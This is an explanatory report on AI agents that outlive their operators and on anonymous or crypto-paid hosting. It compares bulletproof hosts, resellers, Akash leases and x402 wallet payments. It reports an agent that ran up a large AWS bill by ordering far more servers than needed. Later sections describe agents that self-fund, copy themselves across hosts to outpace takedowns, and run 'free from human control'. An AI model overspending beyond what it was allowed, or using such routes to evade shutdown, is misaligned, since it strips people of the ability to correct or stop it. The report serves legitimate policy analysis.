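# Anonymous and crypto-paid hosting and the search for abandoned AI agents

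## What a hosting payment reveals about the person behind a server

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works towards a goal, such as watching prices or handling a company's mail. Scientific American describes agents as systems "able to make decisions and achieve goals with minimal human oversight". An agent's operator is the person or organisation that set it running and could stop or change it. An agent is abandoned if it carries on after its operator dies, loses access, loses interest or forgets about it.

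Some agents run on the operator's laptop and stop when the lid closes, but an agent meant to work day and night usually runs on a machine belonging to a host, a company that rents out computers in data centres. The usual product is a virtual server, a share of a physical machine that the customer uses as if it were a separate computer. A small one costs about $5 a month. Running the AI model is called inference, and it mostly happens elsewhere, at a model provider that charges for each request. So the operator often has two bills. The agent stops if the hosting bill goes unpaid, but if only the inference bill does, its program may keep running on the server without a model to choose its actions.

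Hosts know most of their customers through payment. A bank card can be traced to a named person, and when charges start to fail, the host has some reason to suspect that the person has gone. Other hosts ask for no identification and accept cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send without a bank. Agents without operators might therefore collect at these hosts, which have no names to look up. But a host can learn less from a card than one might expect, so it also loses less information by not requiring one.

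### Agents that outlast their makers

Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, stated the worry early, in a 2024 essay for The Atlantic, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". He made the argument at more length that October on a podcast, Zittrain, Frazier and Patja's *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024). Zittrain treats being an agent as a matter of degree, which depends on how freely a system chooses its own means, how far it can act outside the chat window, and how well it runs without anyone prompting it.

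Zittrain argued that most services need somebody to keep paying for them. A subscription gives a "natural checkpoint", because the customer has to stay connected to it, and it leaves a "subscription trail that leads back to you". An agent can run without either. "Whoever got it started might be long gone", and the program would carry on unchanged. Zittrain saw two ways to arrange this. One is to use a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep jointly, to endow a program with enough money "to run like a cemetery plot for a long time". The other is to pay for ten years of computing in advance, as a person can already do with a domain name. In his example, somebody puts $500 into a bot that makes a named person miserable wherever they appear online, then forgets the quarrel, and the bot continues.

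Zittrain also proposed that an agent should halt after a certain number of steps until a human restarted it, much as internet routers discard a packet of data after a fixed number of hops so that a misdirected packet cannot circle for ever. He also wanted agents to carry labels that, like licence plates, would give others a way to reach the person behind an agent without publishing that person's name. His cases were analogies and hypotheticals, though, and he did not claim to know how many such agents existed.

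Economists and lawyers have since taken up the worry. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) introduces an essay about agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a legally accountable person or institution. One of the essay's cases is an agent whose creator "intends to monitor it but then dies or disappears". "Untethered" and "abandoned" overlap only in part. An agent that runs on a dead person's credit card is abandoned but easy to trace, while one that an attentive fraudster runs through a shell company is hard to trace but not abandoned.

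### Identity, continuity and contact

The payment-based ownership signal is what a host can learn from a payment record about who is behind a server and whether that person is still there. Its three parts can fail independently.

Identity here means a verified name. A host that takes a card normally holds the cardholder's name and billing address, and the bank that issued the card has checked who its customer is. The host itself may have checked nothing, so it has only a lead that a court or the police can follow to the bank. This is weaker than a know-your-customer check, in which the host verifies the customer's identity directly. A stolen card leads to the wrong person. A company card may lead to the right company and still be of little use, since a shell corporation, as Marginal Revolution puts it, can be "formally owned and traceable" and yet provide "no true defendant".

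Continuity means that the payment method still works. A successful charge shows that the account is open and has money or credit in it, but not that its owner is alive or remembers the server. The host learns much more from a failed charge, which shows that something has changed, usually something ordinary like an expired card.

Contact is a billing address, usually an e-mail address, that somebody reads. Only contact can show that a person is present now, because someone has to reply. A reply is less reliable evidence than it used to be, since an agent with access to its operator's mailbox can also send one.

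### A card-paid server after its operator goes

Suppose that an operator rents a $5 virtual server by card, starts an agent on it and dies a month later. At first nothing changes, because the host stored the card details at signup and can keep charging the card each month without any action from the cardholder. In the host's records, the operator is still a customer in good standing and can't be distinguished from a satisfied one.

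How the charges end depends on how the operator left. When an operator dies, a relative or executor usually tells the bank, the bank closes the account, and the next monthly charge fails. If the operator has forgotten the server, the charges continue until the card expires or the bank replaces it after a loss or fraud. An operator who has lost the password can see the charge on their statement and ask the bank to block it.

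Two ordinary arrangements can delay the first failed charge. Card networks run updating services that let a bank send a replacement card's number and expiry date to merchants that held the old one. Not every bank or merchant takes part, but where both do, the subscription continues after the card is replaced, and a forgetful customer never has to come back to the host to enter new details. A company card can have a similar effect, because the payer is an organisation and payments can continue after the employee who set up the server leaves. Someone in accounts may see a small monthly charge they don't recognise and leave it alone for fear of switching off something that matters. If many services share the card, the company also has good reason to keep it valid. The host then has a record of a real and solvent payer, but possibly none of the company's current staff know that the agent exists.

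Once a charge does fail, the host typically tries the card again over the following days and sends notices to the billing address. If no payment arrives it suspends the server, which means switching it off or cutting it from the network, and later deletes it together with its data. Each host sets its own intervals in its terms, and one company's schedule is a poor guide to another's. The structure matters more than any single figure:

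time the agent runs after the operator goes = time until the first failed charge + time the host waits before suspending

The host controls only how long a server keeps running after a payment fails, and it has a commercial reason to keep that period short because it is giving away computing. It sets no limit on how long payments can continue before one fails, which could be many years for a forgotten server with an updated card. The agent stops when the host suspends the server. Deletion comes later, and the delay matters mainly to anyone who wants to recover what was on the disk.

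Automatic billing weakens one half of Zittrain's case for subscriptions. It preserves the trail back to a person but largely removes the checkpoint, since payments on a stored card continue without anyone having to act.

Small bills make it worse, because people have little reason to look at them. In July 2026, a pricing fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) produced absurd estimated bills. TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026) describes one customer who was told he had run up $1.5 billion in fees on an account that had cost him a cent in most months for six years. The head of marketing at a British charity, whose previous bill had been 43 cents, went through the account with a support team "in full panic mode". So the contact part of the signal can work well when the sum is frightening enough. But journalists could only interview customers who had read their alerts. Accounts whose owners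 had died or moved on would have received the same alerts with no response, and nobody has reported how many there were.

### The same server on a prepaid balance

An operator can pay in advance with cryptocurrency at a host that asks for no identification. The operator sends the money from a wallet, the set of cryptographic keys that controls it. The host credits the payment to the operator's account and deducts the price of the server as time passes.

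When a customer pays in cryptocurrency, the host sees a payment from an address on a public ledger, without a bank-verified name. The host can reach the customer only by e-mail, if it asked for an address, and the customer may have created that address for the purpose. The host can keep charging a card until someone or something stops the arrangement, but it can't draw money from a cryptocurrency wallet, so the hosting ends unless someone or something keeps sending payments.

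The host instead gets a balance that runs out. Dividing the balance by the rate of spending gives the runway, or how long a server or agent can keep running. Zittrain's $500 on a $5-a-month server gives 100 months, a little over eight years, provided that the price holds, the host stays in business and it accepts so large a payment in advance. His ten years of computing would cost $600 on the same terms. If the agent also spent $20 a month on model calls from the same money, the $500 would last 20 months. Early agents already stopped this way. *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, in The New Atlantis, describes trying AutoGPT, a program that sets itself tasks in a loop and keeps going until it finishes the job or "runs out of money on your API key", the credential that ties model calls to a paying account.

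A falling balance is a poor sign that a customer is gone. A customer who paid for a year and then died looks the same to the host as one who is content, until the low-balance notice brings no new payment. By then the server is about to stop anyway. The host finds out fairly soon if the operator topped up every month, but if the operator paid for five years in advance, the host learns nothing until that time runs out.

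Anonymity removes the customer's name, and prepayment sets a date when the server will stop, which a card-paid server lacks. The two often occur together, but a host can take cryptocurrency and still demand a passport, and some hosts sell prepaid credit by card. A prepaid server also stops on schedule only if nobody refills the balance. A self-funding agent, one that pays for its own computing from money it earns or holds, could refill it without an operator, and its payments would look like those of a living customer.

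### A bill that reached its operator

The best-documented recent case of a person bearing an agent's costs comes from DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026 an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request there, calling itself "a friendly AI agent". *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message. The agent asked the volunteers to register it so that it could index the network before the AWS key its user had given it expired the following week. The volunteers told it to read the guide and ask its owner for permission.

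The agent came back with a plan to scan the network and the machines to do it. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), it had chosen five large AWS servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, and then applied its deployment template repeatedly, duplicating all of it. Commenters thought a $5 server would have been enough. After seeing the plan, some of the volunteers tried to waste the agent's money, and Lan Tian devotes a section to running up its AWS traffic charges. After about a day the operator stepped in and wrote that the agent was off, with "the cost too high and much charges on card". A request followed for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum to cover an AWS bill of $6,531.30, which AWS later cut to $1,894.

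Those figures deserve some caution. The trade press took them from Lan Tian, who took them from the operator. Logan Kelly, who writes for a vendor of agent-control software, looked for the underlying records and found that the original request requires a sign-in to view, the donation message is missing from the mailing list's public archive, and Lan Tian's post gives the bill as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another. Tutorial of Life quotes the operator more fully in an AI-assisted blog post, *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), but says it did not verify the bill. One DN42 member had suspected a scam from the first message, and a person asking strangers for money has a motive to inflate the sum. The sequence of events is better supported than the amount, since Lan Tian was writing about exchanges in the volunteers' own channels, and the complaint about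 card charges came about an hour before the appeal for donations.

InfoQ concludes that the alarm came from the credit card, not from AWS, and points out that billing data can lag a day behind spending. Kelly adds that AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and that nobody outside knows whether this operator had set any alert. The case therefore shows that there was no working alarm, but not that a properly configured one failed.

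For abandoned agents, the more important fact is that this operator was alive and checking the card. If they had died on 8 May, the charges would have mounted until the card reached its limit or the bank's fraud checks intervened, and AWS would have started sending notices soon after. The key's expiry would have stopped the agent from ordering more machines but left the existing ones running. At over $6,000 a day, the spending would have ended quickly either way. Nobody would notice the $5-a-month server, which could run for more than a century for the price of one day at that rate.

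Even heavy use can go unnoticed when there is no bill. Thieves stole a credential from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and spent $600,000 of model credits over three weeks. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* explains that spending had no natural ceiling because a developer had given METR the credits for free. METR was also accustomed to large volumes.

The DN42 volunteers never had the card details, which AWS held. They had a username, and when they wanted the operator's consent, they had to ask the agent to get it.

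## How anonymous and crypto-paid hosting works

AWS could trace the DN42 agent's bill to a card, and a court could trace the card to a person. Many hosts have less information about their customers. How much they have depends on what they ask for at signup and on how many companies stand between the customer and the physical machine. The number of companies also determines who can switch a server off, which matters once the person who rented it has gone.

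Five kinds of hosting can leave a server without a known payer. Privacy-focused hosts ask for little personal information and say they obey the law. Bulletproof hosts shield their customers from complaints and police. Resellers rent ordinary servers from a larger company and resell them for cryptocurrency. Decentralized compute markets match customers with independent machine owners through a blockchain. Some services let a program pay from its own wallet without opening an account. These kinds overlap, and a bulletproof host is often a reseller too.

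### Cryptocurrency and anonymity

Paying for a server in cryptocurrency often doesn't make the customer anonymous. Anyone can follow coins from one address to the next on Bitcoin's public ledger, and the payer may be identified once the trail reaches a company that knows who its customers are, most often an exchange, where people swap ordinary money for coins. Users questioned for *Holistic Privacy and Usability of a Cryptocurrency Wallet* (2021) generally understood this, and one called Bitcoin "twitter for your money". Other coins, such as Monero and Zcash, can hide more of each payment. Some users felt safer with them, while others feared that merely using one would draw attention. Many still held most of their funds in Bitcoin and Ethereum.

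A host that takes Bitcoin without asking who the customer is has no name on file, though an investigator who obtains records from the exchange where the customer bought the coins may find one. If the customer abandons an agent, the host can see that the server is still running but has nobody to ask whether it is still wanted. The police could perhaps find the payer, but they have no reason to look unless the agent does harm.

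Anonymous hosting here means any hosting for which the provider has not verified who is paying, whatever the currency. Payment method alone does not determine this, because a host that accepts crypto may check passports and a server paid for by card may be rented under a false name.

### Hosts that ask for little

A privacy-focused host sells an ordinary virtual server on a prepaid balance, and may not even ask for an e-mail address.

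Privacy-focused hosts sell a way to rent a server without revealing who you are. *VaulTor* (2024), a proposal for running hidden websites safely on other people's machines, considers whether an ordinary cloud server would be enough. The site's owner could log in and upload files through Tor, a network that relays traffic so that a server cannot see where its visitors are. But the owner would still have to rent the server, and the proposal notes that "provisioning cloud services isn't anonymous".

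Lawful customers have reasons to want an anonymous server. *Dizzy* (2022), a large survey of websites reachable only through Tor, gives the example of whistleblowers who pass classified documents to news organisations and must stay anonymous. Those whistleblowers visit a site rather than rent a server, but a dissident publishing from a country with a hostile government has much the same need, as does someone hiding from a violent former partner. Other customers dislike giving their card details to one more company.

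Researchers have written more about criminal hosts than about why lawful ones collect so little customer data, so the lawful hosts' motives are partly guesswork, though some follow from the business itself. A host that keeps no customer records can't have them stolen or be ordered by a court to hand them over. Cryptocurrency payments are final, whereas a cardholder can dispute a charge months later and leave the host with the loss. European data protection law also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. A less attractive motive is that asking no questions wins customers who could not answer them, and a host has little commercial reason to find out how many there are.

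Customers of an anonymous host may also know little about who they are dealing with. In its crawl of Tor sites, *Dizzy* found 18 addresses that tried to impersonate an offshore hosting company, which also had a similar site on the ordinary web.

A privacy-focused host can shut off a server as easily as any other host, even when it can't comply with an order to name the customer. Since it claims to obey the law, it should respond to a court order or a well-founded complaint by writing to the customer, if it has an address, and then suspending the server. An abandoned agent that sends spam from such a host should not last long, because nobody will answer the complaint, but one that bothers nobody can run until the balance runs out.

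### Hosts that shield their customers

A bulletproof host may hold no more customer data than a privacy-focused one, but the two respond differently to complaints. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with other American agencies and counterparts in five countries, defines a bulletproof host as a provider that "knowingly and intentionally" markets and leases infrastructure to cybercriminals. These hosts do not deal in good faith with subpoenas, court orders or victims' complaints. Some impose burdensome procedures and require extensive documents from the police before they will consider taking anything down.

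Some bulletproof hosts own their machines, but according to CISA they increasingly resell machines leased or stolen from legitimate hosts, data centres and cloud companies, which may not know about it. The host can then spread its customers over many networks, so that they make up only a small part of each and a defender who blocked a whole network would also cut off many innocent users. If a network that the host runs itself gets a bad reputation, the host can register a new network number within two to five business days and move its internet addresses there.

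Shell companies do a similar job on the legal side. The U.S. Treasury's July 2025 press release *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* describes Aeza Group, a St Petersburg host that served ransomware gangs and a Russian drug market. Aeza leased internet addresses to criminals through a British company, Aeza International, so any firm that looked up the owner of those addresses would have found a registered British business. SecurityWeek reported in November 2025 that after the sanctions, Aeza's people turned to another British front, Hypercore, and to companies registered in Serbia and Uzbekistan, and that one associate helped set up new payment methods. An outsider could find all of these companies on a public register but learn very little there about who ran the servers.

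Bulletproof hosts know something about their customers. According to SecurityWeek, Media Land, a Russian host that Britain, America and Australia sanctioned that same month, had a man whose job included collecting payments and coordinating with the criminals who used the service. A host with staff like that may know its customers quite well, at least by nickname and habit, but they are anonymous to everyone else because the host won't share what it knows. Such a host might notice a silent customer sooner than a large cloud company would, and it is no more willing than other hosts to give away computing. Unlike other hosts, it disregards complaints, so an abandoned agent that harms outsiders could carry on there for as long as the money lasts.

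Bulletproof hosts don't fully control whether their servers stay online. The company that leases them the machines can end the contract, and police can seize equipment in a country that cooperates, so their resistance to takedowns is partly a sales claim. CyberBunker, the subject of the case study *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), had published a "Stay Online Policy", but German prosecutors in Koblenz charged eight suspects over the host. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, a senior British police officer said that such hosting "can appear resistant" to takedowns.

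### Resold servers and the First VPN case

A reseller opens an account with a large hosting company, pays by card or invoice, and rents out the servers to its own customers, some of whom pay in cryptocurrency. It can do this without criminal intent. The large company has verified the reseller, but it may see an account with several hundred servers without knowing that several hundred different people use them. The reseller may know no more about those people than any other crypto-paid host does.

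Complaints about one of these servers usually go to the large company, because the internet address belongs to it. The company writes to the reseller, and the reseller writes to its customer. The chain can be longer, and a message can go unanswered at any link. But either company can shut the server down without knowing who the end customer is.

The chain also affects how long an abandoned agent can run. If an operator prepays a reseller for five years and then dies, the server still depends on the reseller paying its own bill every month. If the reseller closes or lets its card lapse, the large company will suspend everything on the account, including servers with years of credit left. The agent therefore stops when the customer's balance runs out or the reseller fails, whichever comes first. With a five-year balance, a small reseller may well fail first.

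The name at the top of the chain can mean little, as a 2026 case shows. First VPN sold virtual private network connections, which hide where a customer's traffic comes from by routing it through another party's server. According to the FBI's *“First VPN Service” Used by Ransomware Actors to Compromise Systems* (2026), the service had run since about 2014, with 32 exit servers in 27 countries, and at least 25 ransomware groups had used it. On 19 and 20 May 2026, French and Dutch authorities dismantled 33 of its servers in an operation that Eurojust (2026), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, helped coordinate.

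In July the US sanctioned First VPN and its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*, he bought infrastructure under false identities, including "Maksim Sorin" and "Roman Chabanenko". Internet providers had complained so often about traffic from First VPN's servers that some of the companies he bought from might otherwise have refused to deal with him. First VPN then rented servers to its own customers and advertised on criminal forums that it kept no record of who they were.

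So the customer names that the upstream companies had on file for First VPN's servers belonged to people who did not exist. The Treasury did not say how Rashevskyi paid or what checks the companies ran, so it is unclear whether a proper know-your-customer check would have caught him. The case does not show that he paid his suppliers anonymously in cryptocurrency, because its cryptocurrency evidence concerns First VPN's own accounts. *OFAC Sanctions FirstVPN and Ransomware Enablers Behind Attacks on Americans*, a post by TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing, says the Treasury listed five addresses that all appeared to be at a single exchange, Cryptomus. Investigators could still connect these addresses to the service. A sanctions listing is an administrative decision, and no court has to test the evidence first.

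First VPN was not abandoned, and its administrator had good reason to keep paying his suppliers. But if he had died in April, they would have written to Maksim Sorin.

### One lease on a decentralized market

In a decentralized compute market, customers rent machines from independent owners, and a blockchain holds the money and records the deal. Akash is one such market, and Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes a lease from beginning to end.

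The customer specifies what to run, what resources it needs and the most they will pay. They post this request to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about 5 ACT. One ACT, Akash's compute credit, is worth about one dollar. The request opens an order for about five minutes, and machine owners, which Akash calls providers, usually send in bids within two minutes. Bidders must also put down a deposit, so that nobody can flood the market with free bids.

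Akash quotes prices in millionths of an ACT per block, the batch of transactions that the network adds to its ledger about every six seconds. In Akash's example, three providers bid 9,000, 8,500 and 9,200, and the customer takes the 8,500 bid. The blockchain records a lease at that price. The customer then sends the provider the full details of the software directly, off the public ledger, and the provider starts it, typically within a minute.

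The network's code holds the deposit in escrow and pays the provider from it for as long as the lease lasts.

At 8,500 millionths of an ACT (0.0085 ACT) per block, a 5 ACT deposit lasts 588 blocks, or just under an hour. (Akash's own example mistakenly gives the payment as 0.00085 ACT per block, which makes the deposit seem to last ten times as long.) A small agent needs a much cheaper server. A month has about 432,000 blocks, so a $5-a-month server would cost about 12 millionths of an ACT per block, and the minimum deposit would last the month.

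According to older Akash Network documentation, the ledger settles each lease only occasionally, because moving money every six seconds for every lease would congest the network. At each settlement, it multiplies the price by the number of blocks since the last one and credits the provider. If the escrow can't cover all of those blocks, the ledger pays for as many whole blocks as it can, gives the provider the remainder and marks the account as overdrawn. In the example, the 588 blocks cost 4.998 ACT, and the provider also receives the remaining 0.002 ACT.

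A lease ends when the customer closes it, the provider closes it, or the escrow reaches zero. If either party closes it, the customer gets the unspent escrow back. Akash says providers rarely close leases. If the escrow reaches zero, the software stops at once. The older documentation says only that a provider "may" close a lease whose funds have run out, so a provider could in principle keep running the software for free, though it has no obvious reason to.

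A customer who dies or loses the wallet keys can no longer close the lease or add money to it, so the lease normally ends when the escrow is empty. If the lease closes early, any money left goes back to a wallet that perhaps nobody can open. Akash doesn't send low-balance alerts to customers who manage deployments from their own wallets, and tells them to monitor the balance themselves. Murty recalls in *Automatic Escrow Top-Up* that in the early days an app could go offline this way, often without warning. For services meant to run indefinitely, Akash suggests a deposit that covers 30 to 90 days. If an operator followed that advice and then disappeared, the agent could run for at most about three months, unless something else could refill the escrow.

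Customers can also use this market without handling cryptocurrency. Akash Network's *How funding works* describes the Console, a website where they can buy credits with a card. The Console converts the credits to ACT and keeps about two days' cost in each deployment's escrow. On the blockchain the lease is settled in crypto like any other, but a card record also exists. If the customer disappears, how long the agent runs depends mainly on whether they had turned on Auto Top-Up, which is off by default. Without it, the Console sends an e-mail as credits run low, and the deployments close when the money runs out. With it, the Console charges the card without sending a warning, "because there is nothing to act on", and the agent runs until the card fails, as it would on an ordinary card-paid server.

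Customers can also set a runtime limit, after which the Console closes the deployment unless somebody extends the limit. This is close to the halt that Zittrain wanted for agents, but deployments have no limit by default.

Most of the vetting on Akash is customers checking providers. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* describes "audited attributes", with which other members of the network vouch for a provider, and a customer can choose to accept bids only from providers that a particular auditor has approved. A provider deciding whether to bid sees the computing resources the customer wants and the maximum price.

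### Software that pays from its own wallet

On Akash a customer at least posts an order and keeps an escrow. Newer payment systems do away with even that much. The best known is x402, which takes its name from an existing web code, 402, meaning "Payment Required". Cloudflare's *x402* and Coinbase's *How it works*, from an internet infrastructure company and a cryptocurrency exchange that both support the system, describe nearly the same sequence:

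1. A program asks a server for something, such as an answer from an AI model. It could equally be an hour of server time.
2. The server replies with code 402 and states the price, the coins it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The program signs a payment with its wallet key and sends the same request again with the signed payment attached.
4. The seller checks the payment, or asks a go-between called a facilitator to check it, and does the work.
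5. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the seller returns the result with a confirmation.

The facilitator never holds the money. It passes on a payment that the program has already signed, and it may also cover the blockchain's transaction fee, according to *SoK*, a survey of payment systems for agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). The usual coin is USDC, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency meant to hold a fixed value, in this case one US dollar). Sellers can charge a fixed amount, or they can ask the program to authorise a maximum and then charge only for what it used, which suits metered computing.

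The buyer needs only a wallet and, according to Cloudflare, can do without accounts, credentials and session tokens. Circle, the company that issues USDC, notes that the buyer may be an app under human control, an AI agent or any other program. The seller can't easily tell which, and it makes no difference to the sale. *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a separate draft proposal posted with the IETF, which sets internet standards, explicitly distinguishes payment from identification. It uses code 402 for payment problems and the older code 401 for failures to prove identity that are unrelated to payment.

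In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) argues that banks shut agents out by requiring government identification, whereas anyone or anything can generate a pair of cryptographic keys and start paying. Xu proposes a design in which agents bid for computing from their own wallets with money they have earned, so that they "can maintain themselves without human financial intermediation". Xu says that today's agents still depend on a person who holds the bank account or the keys. The independence that Xu presents as a benefit would also let an agent outlast its operator, because there would be no stored card to fail or customer account to lapse. When the wallet is empty, the seller sends another 402 response, which only the program receives.

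Several things limit this independence. The wallet may belong to an account that a person opened with a company such as Coinbase, which offers accounts for agents. The company may know the account's owner even though the seller does not. The operator can also set rules in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe wallets that enforce budgets and approval requirements, and allowances that cap what an agent may spend from somebody else's funds. If a person had to renew the allowance every month, the agent would stop soon after that person stopped renewing it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a payment can carry a valid authorisation and still be a misuse. A signature proves only that somebody or something used the key, not that a living person wanted the purchase.

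Buying AI inference is also difficult. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that credit for model requests is tied to an account at one vendor, so an agent can't transfer its quota to another agent or spend its balance at another company. Even an agent with enough money could lose its model when its operator's account closes, unless it finds a seller that takes payment per request. Li and colleagues have some reason to make the problem look serious, because they are proposing a new coin to solve it, and they also report that x402 handled millions of transactions within months of its launch. Still, the constraint is real for any agent whose vendor requires an account.

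### The five kinds compared

The table shows what information the provider typically holds on each part of the payment-based ownership signal, and who can stop the server. Individual companies differ, and a host in any row could start checking passports, which would change the entries even if customers paid the same way.

| Kind of hosting | Identity | Continuity | Contact | Who can switch the server off |
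|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-focused host | No verified name; often a blockchain address | Prepaid balance | An e-mail address, if the host asks for one | The host, including after a complaint or court order |
| Bulletproof host | Perhaps a nickname, which the host keeps from outsiders | Renewal payments | Sometimes direct dealings with staff | The host; any company that leases it machines; police who can reach the equipment |
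| Reseller of ordinary servers | The upstream company knows the reseller, perhaps under a false name; the reseller may know nobody | The customer's balance and the reseller's own bill | Messages pass down the chain | The reseller or the upstream company |
| Decentralized compute market (Akash) | A blockchain account; a card record if the customer used the Console | Escrow balance, or a working card with Auto Top-Up | None through the blockchain; e-mail through the Console | The holder of the customer's keys or the machine owner; otherwise it stops when the escrow is empty |
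| Service that takes payment from a program's wallet | A wallet address | Each new payment | None required; the request for payment goes to the program | The seller, or anyone who can empty or restrict the wallet |

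## Three views on whether abandoned agents will gather there

A privacy-focused host, a reseller or a decentralized market can run a server for a customer nobody can identify. Existing writing on the subject, or near it, points towards three answers on whether abandoned agents will gather there. On the gathering view, agents without operators end up in anonymous hosting because nothing there requires a human. On the self-clearing view, they disappear from it when the prepaid money runs out. On the stay-put view, most of them remain on the ordinary servers where their operators started them.

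### Abandoned, released and escaped agents

Much of this writing concerns agents that lost their operators by means other than abandonment. A person may release an agent on purpose, giving it money and keys and keeping no way to stop it. An agent may also escape by copying itself to a machine its operator doesn't control. An abandoned agent may have done nothing unusual, and its operator may have expected to be around.

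Agents with these different histories end up on different servers. Someone who releases an agent can choose a host that will be hard to shut down. An escaped agent has to find a seller that will deal with it, which probably rules out companies that check passports. A forgotten agent is wherever its operator put it, and the operator may have chosen that host for its price or because they already had an account. So even if escaped agents would prefer anonymous hosts, forgotten ones might be somewhere else.

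An agent can move from one group to another. Someone may release an agent, follow its progress for a year while still able to change it, and then lose interest, at which point it is abandoned too.

### The gathering view

The argument for gathering has five premises:

1. Banks, and the hosts that rely on bank cards, deal only with people and organisations.
2. A cryptocurrency wallet obeys whoever or whatever holds its keys, so an agent can hold money and spend it.
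3. Some hosts and markets sell computing to any wallet that pays.
4. An agent that earns as much as it spends can go on paying them after its operator has gone.
5. Agents on ordinary hosting stop sooner, because a card or account in a person's name eventually fails.

So over the years, a growing share of the agents still running without operators will be in anonymous hosting. The writers who lean this way each defend only some of these steps, and they say the least about the last one.

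Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, states the first two premises most bluntly. In *Crypto was not made for humans*, Qureshi (2026) writes that the traditional monetary system accepts only humans, businesses and governments as holders of money, and that nobody has worked out how a bank would run money-laundering checks on an agent. Qureshi argues that crypto avoids this problem: "A wallet is a wallet, it's just code." The essay also reports that a group called Conway Research has just built agents that work to earn their own computing costs. Qureshi writes that crypto "can't be turned off". That may be true of a large blockchain, but an agent also needs a server, which its owner can shut down. Qureshi's fund stands to gain if agents adopt crypto, though Qureshi admits at the start, against that interest, that the fund still signs legal contracts because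 it doesn't trust code to be the only binding agreement.

In a podcast interview, Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), the same investor went further, arguing that crime is what an agent can do more easily than a person, because nobody can put an agent in jail. But the law can still act against the company that rents out the machine, as it did with the sanctions on bulletproof hosts.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties an agent would need to do without people. It must be able to carry out tasks without live supervision, and to get and spend enough money to keep running "without a fixed human sponsor". It must also be able to move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down, and to change its behaviour as conditions change. Qu, Zhao and colleagues write that such an agent may keep running even if its operator "loses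 interest or disappears".

They expect agents to reach this state in four levels, each adding a property. At level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the means of payment, and stopping the agent is trivial. At level 2 the agent controls its own funds and covers its costs:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

A level 2 agent still depends on one host or account. If the host shuts the server down, the agent stops, however much money is in its wallet. A level 3 agent can start copies of itself elsewhere, and it survives as long as it starts them faster than others take them down. Suppose hosts shut down three copies a month. An agent with ten copies that starts four new ones a month grows by one copy a month, while an agent that starts only two has none left after ten months. A level 4 agent can also rewrite its own strategies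 and code.

On this scale, having money in a wallet does not by itself put an agent out of reach, even if the host doesn't know who owns it. Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists and that agents are still poor at earning money, but they call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. Their argument doesn't require anonymity, only hosts and model sellers that accept cryptocurrency.

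Qu and colleagues also consider who would hold the money once an agent had copied itself. Each copy could have its own wallet and keep what it earned, or all the copies could share one wallet that the developer set up and can draw on. In a mixed design, each copy keeps a private wallet and sends part of any surplus to one it shares with the developer. They expect the designs that pay the developer to appear first. A developer who shares the agents' only wallet can stop them by withdrawing the money, but only while alive and in possession of the keys. If the developer dies without passing on the keys, nobody can do this, and the agents keep the money and can still spend it. In the mixed design, the copies would continue sending part of their surplus to the shared wallet, even though nobody was using it.

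Some developers make sure in advance that they can't intervene. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports interviews with developers, founders and other experts about agents that run on blockchains and in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. An agent can keep its wallet keys there. The paper describes these agents with a borrowed phrase, "free from human control". It distinguishes autonomous agents, which some higher power could still take control of, from sovereign agents, whose decisions no higher power can override. The interviewees wanted decentralization, privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership, and they chose this kind of infrastructure because it is hard to interfere with. Their agents are therefore closer to being deliberately released than to being forgotten.

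Botao Amber Hu, one of the three interviewers, has since written about abandonment. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) begins with an agent that somebody puts on a blockchain to earn money. Its owner then dies, loses the phrase that unlocks the wallet, or is an online collective whose members have stopped taking part. The blockchain doesn't record the abandonment, because its rules can't distinguish a dead owner from a sleeping one. The agent goes on trading, but nobody corrects it any more. Its models are retired and replaced, its memory fills up, and over time its behaviour comes to depend on whatever brings in money. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral, after domestic animals that have gone wild. In their account, a feral agent can't die. It freezes when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction, and anyone can restart it by topping up the wallet, even decades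 later.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* is speculative design, built around an invented technical standard dated 2035. The standard would require every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry recorded the owner's death, the heir would have a fixed period in which to claim the agent. If the heir did not claim it, verified humans would vote for a new steward, and if too few voted, the agent would pass into common ownership. Hu and Fangting then attack their own scheme, with language models helping to play both sides. In this exercise, thieves bribe registrars to declare a living owner dead and take her agents. In the last round, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks for it and becomes its own heir.

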